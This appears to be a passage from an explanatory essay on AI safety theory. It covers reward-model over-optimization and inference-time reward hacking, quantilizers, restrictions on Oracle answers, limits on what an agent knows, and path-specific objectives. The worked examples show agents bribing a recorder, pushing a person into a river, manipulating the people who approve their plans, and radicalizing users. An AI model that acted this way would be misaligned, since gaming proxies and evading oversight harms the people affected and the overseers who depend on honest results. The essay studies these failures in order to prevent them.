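To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of people, and trained smaller ones on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. The peak true reward followed the predicted curve closely, with R² between 0.95 and 0.99. For the smallest reward models, though, log M fit about as well as its square root. The researchers also located each peak using the true reward, which developers don't have. And the theory doesn't predict how much true reward developers would lose by optimizing past the peak.

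### Over-optimization when a model answers

Best-of-n sampling can over-optimize without any further training, and recent work has looked for ways to prevent this. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) compare this over-optimization to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. As n grows, the top score is more likely to be an overestimate.

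Their theorem that the true reward has at most one turning point as n grows is too strong as stated. It holds if the true reward rises and then falls along the scale of scores, but a more complicated relationship can produce two turning points. For example, if scores x are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the true reward is x − 1.95x² + 1.11x³, the average true reward rises until n = 2, falls until n = 5 and then rises again. Someone who stopped at the first peak would miss the later gains. In other cases the true reward falls from the start, so no amount of optimization helps.

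One of their remedies is soft best-of-n, which usually picks a high-scoring answer but not always the top one. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, finds the best setting, but it needs true rewards for a sample of answers. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tried soft selection on models that control robots, with 75 candidate actions at a time. Moderate softness worked better than always taking the top-scoring action, but no single setting was best throughout, and the paper calls the benefit modest.

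*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) lowers the scores of unusual answers instead. It trains a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers, and treats a poor prediction as a sign that an answer is unfamiliar to the reward model. In its tests, ordinary best-of-n improved and then got worse as n grew, as usual, while the cautious version kept improving. This suggests that the number of bits matters less than whether the agent uses them to select answers that the reward model scores unreliably.

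### How many bits a safe objective needs

Another approach is to ask how good an objective would have to be for unlimited optimization to be safe. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* proves a lower bound for an agent that knows its environment and perfectly maximizes a proxy reward. True rewards lie between −1 and 1, and an average below some threshold v counts as a catastrophe. Then, to be safe,

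bits the proxy carries about the true reward ≥ (1/p) × D(v‖b)

Here p is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any one chosen outcome, and b is the average true reward from maximizing an arbitrary objective, plus half its standard deviation. D(v‖b) is the KL divergence between two biased coins that land heads with probabilities v and b.

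The proof ranks all outcomes by proxy reward. Since the agent can't reliably reach any particular outcome, its results are spread over at least the top 1/p outcomes. To avoid catastrophe, these outcomes must have an average true reward of at least v, far above the average for randomly chosen outcomes. The proxy must therefore contain information about the true reward of each one. Because the paper assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, the total information required is the sum of these amounts.

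If v is 0.5 and b is 0.001, D(v‖b) is about 4 bits. If p is one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. A computer can easily store that much, though it is a lot for a person to write. In its example of a coding agent, the paper suggests that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that a safe objective would have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. The strength of the conclusion depends on these quantities, which nobody has measured.

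The result also assumes that rewards are independent, so learning how good one outcome is doesn't help predict how good any other is. Real preferences aren't independent, since someone who dislikes one blackout will dislike most others. A second theorem therefore groups outcomes into cells, where all outcomes in a cell have the same reward and rewards are independent between cells. The formula stays the same, except that p becomes the probability of reaching a chosen cell.

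The paper argues that this probability could still be tiny, because similar outcomes should be about equally attainable. In its extreme case, either every outcome in a cell is attainable or none is. But a cell could also be broad, like "the power stays on and nobody gets hurt". A capable agent could almost always bring about some history that fits this description, even though each exact history may be nearly impossible to bring about deliberately. With p close to 1, the bound in the example falls from 4 billion bits to 4 bits.

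The theorem also assumes that people's preferences are independent of which outcomes are attainable. This seems doubtful too, since people form their preferences in the world they live in and tend to value things that can exist in it. So the theorem makes a clear case that perfectly optimizing a fixed objective *can* require an enormous amount of information, but it doesn't establish that real objectives do.

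The paper's other main result, called Goldilocks' law, is about limited optimization. However few bits of information a designer can provide, there is a proxy and a strength of optimization with which a Boltzmann optimizer does better than its baseline. The baseline consists of the best policies that someone could choose without any information.

The proof uses a proxy equal to a small multiple η of the true reward plus independent noise. When the strength of optimization is close to zero, increasing it raises the true reward at a rate of η times the variance in true reward among the baseline's policies, because the noise cancels out on average. A little optimization therefore increases the true reward as long as these policies differ in true reward.

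This theorem requires much weaker assumptions than the lower bound, but it proves less. It shows only that a helpful proxy exists. Even slight optimization of a flawed proxy does harm if the proxy tends to favour the worse of the baseline's policies. The theorem also doesn't establish how large the gain is or where the safe range ends.

### When the baseline is unsafe

All these limits are relative to the baseline, so how much safety they provide depends on how safe the baseline is. If the baseline causes a disaster once in 1,000 decisions, a 1/16-quantilizer could cause one in up to 16 of every 1,000, and a 1/1,000-quantilizer could cause one every time. Even a single bit can be too much. If the baseline would press the power button half the time, 1 bit is enough to make pressing it certain.

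*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple. This doesn't require inspecting every apple, but it does require a heap that is mostly good. The heap corresponds to a trusted distribution, and the paper leaves open where such distributions come from.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* treats an untrained neural network as a typical harmless baseline. A robot controlled by one will probably fall over. But developers of language models start from a model that has already learned to write and program from human text, and much of what people have written is harmful. The argument that random behaviour is safe doesn't apply to such a model. Goldilocks' law can still show that a little optimization improves on this baseline, but if the baseline is dangerous, the improved model may be too.

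The same number of bits can also achieve more with a more capable baseline. Random typing produces a working computer virus so rarely that selecting one would exceed even a generous limit. A model that writes good code might produce one fairly often, so a few bits could be enough. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests building a quantilizer by sampling from a generative model under suitable conditions, such as a high score. This is practical, but the resulting quantilizer keeps whatever behavior the model has learned.

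A safer baseline doesn't remove the basic trade-off. A plan that a person would think of once in a billion tries takes about 30 bits to find, and a quantilizer that strong could also make a one-in-a-billion disaster certain. A limit on bits restricts brilliant and terrible plans alike, because both are rare. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a safety plan from Google DeepMind, rejects limits on the amount of optimization mainly because they are unlikely to be worth the loss in performance. They restrict an agent's planning everywhere, including where it would do no harm.

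## Whether optimization can be confined to approved channels

In a thread of short posts begun around 2019, Hobson proposed that an AI should steer the world only through channels that people have optimized to carry its decisions. Such a rule would limit the routes an agent can use rather than how well it can plan, so the agent could plan at full capacity wherever people want it to act.

A reader asked what counts as a channel, and how anyone would detect that something "is optimized to convey optimization". An explosion, for example, sends a shockwave through air that nobody made for this purpose. If that rules out the explosion, it seems to rule out many ordinary physical actions too. Hobson thought the answer depended on why the AI wanted the shockwave.

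The reader also pointed out that natural selection, like people, can optimize channels. It has made viruses very good at changing what cells do, so a rule that allowed every optimized channel would allow the one from viruses to cells. Hobson replied that an AI could use a natural route only if people had deliberately built a channel that leads into it.

Hobson saw a bigger flaw in how approved channels can combine. One person makes a channel from A to B, another makes one from B to C, and eventually there is a route from A to Z that nobody wants or even knows about. For example, one person might give an AI access to the internet, while another lets anyone on the internet run programs on their website. Hobson wasn't sure whether an AI that used both would break the rule, and didn't expect a clear answer without a mathematical definition.

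Existing mathematics covers narrower versions of the idea, which limit what an agent can send out, what it can know, or what it has a reason to influence.

### Limiting the output

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) consider an Oracle, an AI that can only answer questions. It could still be dangerous, because its answers might manipulate the people who read them, so one design in the paper restricts the Oracle to a list of permitted answers, in the extreme case just yes and no.

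If the Oracle can affect the world only through its answers, a short list of permitted answers limits how much it can change. With n permitted answers, the Oracle can make any one of them at most n times as likely as a random choice would. A 1/n-quantilizer gives the same guarantee, which holds however much the Oracle knows. With 32 answers, the limit is 5 bits. The limit also applies to everything the answer leads to, because bits are never gained along a chain of causes.

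But if one of the 32 answers would cause a disaster, the limit still allows the Oracle to give it. Safety depends on what is on the list. People can read 32 answers and remove any that look dangerous, but they can't read the 10¹⁸ or so answers that fit into 60 bits. For longer lists, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message and allowing only shorter ones.

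Short answers can still be valuable. For instance, an Oracle could choose which research project to fund from a list. People could then fund that project and another picked at random, and reward the Oracle according to how much better its choice did.

The limit has to cover all the answers that people might combine. Suppose a question has 1,024 possible answers, and people trust any message of up to 5 bits. They might ask one Oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second half. Even if they have checked that each of the 32 possible messages is harmless, some of the 1,024 pairs could be dangerous. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider splitting a question this way safe only if people can verify and reward the first half before they ask for the second. A single Oracle must also maximize only the reward for its next answer, or it might plan a series of answers that are dangerous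 in combination.

Even one short answer can bring about the event it predicts. If an Oracle names the share that will rise most next week, investors may buy that share and push up its price. Armstrong and O'Rourke think the worst questions are those where the Oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it.

### Limiting what the agent knows

Touchette and Lloyd's theorem implies that an agent that knows nothing about part of the world can't reduce the entropy there more than a blind policy could. Suppose there are two rings, each with a marble the agent can shift, but people want it to control only the first marble. If the agent sees only that marble, it can move it to slot 0 every time, but it will get the second into a chosen slot only one time in sixteen.

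This protects only against harm that requires knowledge. An agent can knock over a shelf of vases without knowing how they are arranged. The protection also weakens when an agent acts repeatedly. Bania notes that the sum of the information behind each action limits only some strategies, because an action can also draw on earlier measurements.

Parts of the world also carry information about each other. If someone always starts both marbles in the same slot, you can learn where the second starts by looking at the first. People are connected in this way with almost everything they make or think about.

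An agent may also be able to work out what it can't see. If a known computer program chose the second marble's slot, the agent could run the program to find out which slot it chose. Information learned by calculating instead of observing is logical information.

An overseer could also try to limit this by checking every calculation the agent wants to run and refusing any whose result would make a good predictor much better at guessing how certain people will react. This is meant to let the agent look for a cure for cancer without letting it model the people who approve its plans well enough to manipulate them.

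Helping people and manipulating them require much of the same knowledge. A good plan is one that people would approve, so finding it reveals something about what they approve. An overseer that blocked all information about people would prevent useful work, but if it allowed some, it would have no clear limit on how much to allow.

The overseer would also have trouble judging what the agent has learned. The agent can infer from each refusal that the calculation had some bearing on the protected subject. If the overseer could predict people perfectly, it would allow every result, because none would count as new information. As results accumulated, the overseer would need more time to read them, and with more time to think it might discover that results it had already allowed were informative.

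The choice of measure can hide a leak too. Suppose a reviewer is equally likely to accept or reject a plan, and gives one of four equally likely reasons for a rejection. The agent's uncertainty about the reply is 1 + ½ × 2 = 2 bits. If a calculation shows that the reviewer will reject the plan, the agent still has 2 bits of uncertainty, all of it about the reason. An overseer that compared the totals would see no change, although the agent now knows the decision. (Averaging over both possible results would reveal the missing bit, since the uncertainty falls to 0 if the reviewer is going to accept.)

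Hobson had a simpler idea for detecting whether an AI is using a particular fact. His idea was to run several copies of the AI that differ only in what they firmly believe about that fact, and shut them down if they ever choose different actions. On the second ring, copies with different beliefs about the marble's starting slot would choose different shifts as soon as they tried to steer it. This seems a useful test for one named fact, but it would miss a harmful plan that doesn't depend on that fact, because all the copies would agree on it.

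### Removing the reason to use a route

An agent might not use a route if it had nothing to gain from it. Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the counterfactual Oracle, relies on this. On a few randomly chosen occasions, nobody sees the Oracle's answer, and an automatic system later rewards the Oracle for accuracy. The rest of the time, people read the answer, but the Oracle gets no reward. It gains nothing by influencing its readers, so its answers can be any length.

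A predictor scored only on unread predictions learns to predict what would happen if nobody read them, so its predictions can be wrong once they are published. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies, and its error on unread predictions fell to zero. Publishing a prediction changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the prediction. If a company would have made 6, the network predicted 6, and publishing that prediction raised the profit to 7.8. The published predictions therefore stayed too low.

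Causal influence diagrams show more generally which variables an agent could gain from influencing. They are graphs with arrows from causes to effects, in which some nodes stand for the agent's decisions and others for its utility. *Agent Incentives* (2021) uses them to study instrumental control incentives. Roughly, an agent has such an incentive over a variable if it can get more utility by influencing that variable. For a single decision, this incentive can exist only if a chain of arrows leads from the decision through the variable to the utility.

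Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, remove the incentive by changing what the agent maximizes. They call part of the world delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm on purpose, and they suggest a person's political beliefs as an example. A path-specific objective scores an action by the reward that would follow if the delicate part behaved as it would have after some default action. In symbols,

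score(a) = expected reward after action a, with Z set to its value after action ā

where Z is the delicate part and ā is the default.

Suppose an agent on the ring gets a reward of 1 if the written record says that the marble ended in slot 0. It can affect the record in two ways:

action → final slot → record → reward

action → recorder → record → reward

People approve of the agent acting through the marble but not through the recorder. By default the agent does nothing, so the recorder is honest and careful. The agent can use a quiet machine that moves the marble to slot 0 with 80% reliability. It can also use a loud machine that is 90% reliable but so distracting that the recorder writes down a slot at random.

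| Action | Marble in slot 0 | Ordinary expected reward | Path-specific score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the quiet machine | 80% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Bribe the recorder | 6% | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| Use the quiet machine and bribe the recorder | 80% | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Use the loud machine | 90% | 0.06 | 0.90 |

An ordinary maximizer bribes the recorder. An agent with the path-specific objective gains nothing from bribery, so even a tiny cost would rule it out, but the agent would be indifferent if bribery were free. Unlike the ordinary maximizer, this agent prefers the loud machine, which ruins the record, because its objective doesn't count that damage.

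Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, uses a separate term, "impact incentive", for an agent's tendency to influence something, whether the influence is useful to the agent or just a side effect. The path-specific agent has no control incentive over the recorder, but it has an impact incentive.

Farquhar and colleagues therefore add a condition they call stability, which requires that accidental influence on the delicate part be unlikely to do harm. They compare a suitable system to a puzzle box that opens easily under pressure in the right places but survives random fumbling. They don't know how to prove that a real system is stable.

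### Choosing the default

The path-specific objective depends on what the agent imagines would happen to the delicate part by default. Taylor's *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* (2016) formalized an early version of the idea, which came from Chris Olah. In that version, the default is what would happen under the agent's own usual policy. The agent must choose a policy that scores best when the ignored channel behaves as it would under that same policy, and sometimes only a randomized policy meets this condition.

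In one commenter's example, an agent picks 0 or 1 and wins if its opponent's choice differs, but the opponent sees the agent's choice and copies it, so the agent always loses. Under Taylor's rule, the agent should choose at random and expects to win half the time, because it calculates as if the opponent's choice didn't depend on its own.

The rule can also make an agent ignore useful information. Suppose a coin toss decides whether someone will press a button. After seeing the coin, the agent makes either a paperclip, worth 2 if the button is pressed, or a staple, worth 1 if it isn't. Matching the product to the coin would earn 1.5 on average. But in the agent's imagined world the coin doesn't affect the button, so the agent always makes paperclips and earns 1 on average.

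The default that Farquhar and colleagues prefer avoids this problem. It is a forecast of the delicate part based on the current state, which here includes the coin, and it assumes that the agent will follow some trusted policy. Simpler options are to hold the delicate part at its present value or to use a rule of thumb for how it usually changes.

In one of their examples, which uses a fixed value, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts, and a person is standing on the short path beside a river. The long path earns 1, and the short path earns 10 if it is clear. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river. The path-specific agent assumes that the person will stay put, so it takes the long path, but it takes the short path if the person is already in the river for some other reason.

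They also tested all three defaults in a simulated recommendation service with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Showing users a topic made them more interested in it, so a system could get more clicks by making users' tastes more predictable. The path-specific objectives reduced the change in users' preferences without meaningfully lowering accuracy, and increased training time by less than 15%.

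Preferences still drifted substantially. Even random recommendations changed them somewhat, and accurate ones changed them more because they kept showing people the same topics. Farquhar and colleagues present this as a case where the environment isn't stable, so removing the incentive isn't enough. The experiment supports their claim about incentives, but it suggests the method may help least where a system's ordinary work changes people.

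Armstrong and Gorman's *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021) examines a related weakness. Holding one variable at its default while the others vary as usual works well if the variables are independent. But if the articles that most interest a user are also the most likely to radicalize that user, an agent that gains only from the user's interest will radicalize people as reliably as one that gains from radicalizing them.

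### Adding up the routes

A designer would like to know how much of an agent's influence goes through each route, but none of these methods provides that breakdown. On the ring, using the quiet machine raises the chance that the record shows slot 0 by 74 percentage points, compared with doing nothing. Bribing the recorder raises it by 94 points. Doing both also raises it by 94 points, not 168, because the machine doesn't affect what a bribed recorder writes.

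Separate effects can also add up to too little. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017) imagines two AIs that aim a laser at an approaching asteroid. One supplies the horizontal coordinate and the other the vertical. Each has almost no impact alone, since the laser would miss, but together they deflect the asteroid. In this case the designers want the combination. The same arithmetic would apply if they didn't, and a limit on each route separately would not prevent it. (Transfer entropy has the same difficulty with causes that act only together.)

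Averaging each route's contribution over the possible orders in which the routes come into use makes the contributions add up to the total. The machine then gets 37 points and the bribe 57, for a total of 94. But the machine adds 74 points when used alone and nothing when added to a bribe, so a designer couldn't use these averages to predict what closing a route would achieve.

### Stakes and missing routes

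Even a correct bit count for each route would not show which routes matter, since a single bit can be enough to cut the power to a million homes. Some theory connects information with costs. According to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021), Delvenne and Sandberg extended Touchette and Lloyd's analysis from entropy to a broader class of cost functions. But someone still has to supply the cost function, and people use path-specific objectives because they can't write one for the delicate part.

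Every guarantee here also depends on a complete list of the routes by which a system can have an effect. The limit on an Oracle's influence holds only if its answers are its only effect on the world. Leaving an arrow out of a causal influence diagram amounts to claiming that one thing doesn't affect another. Suppose an AI matches players in an online game and is rewarded when they buy equipment. Its designers might draw arrows for what players learn from a match and how they come to rank the items, but forget that a player who loses equipment in a match will buy replacements.

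Experiments can't fully check such a diagram. Farquhar and colleagues point out that, beyond a single time step, even perfect experiments can't generally determine these path-specific effects without further assumptions. A simulation can supply those assumptions, but its designers have to know which routes to include. People can be wrong even about whether a system is isolated. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that a misconfiguration had given some of its cybersecurity tests internet access when the company believed they had none.
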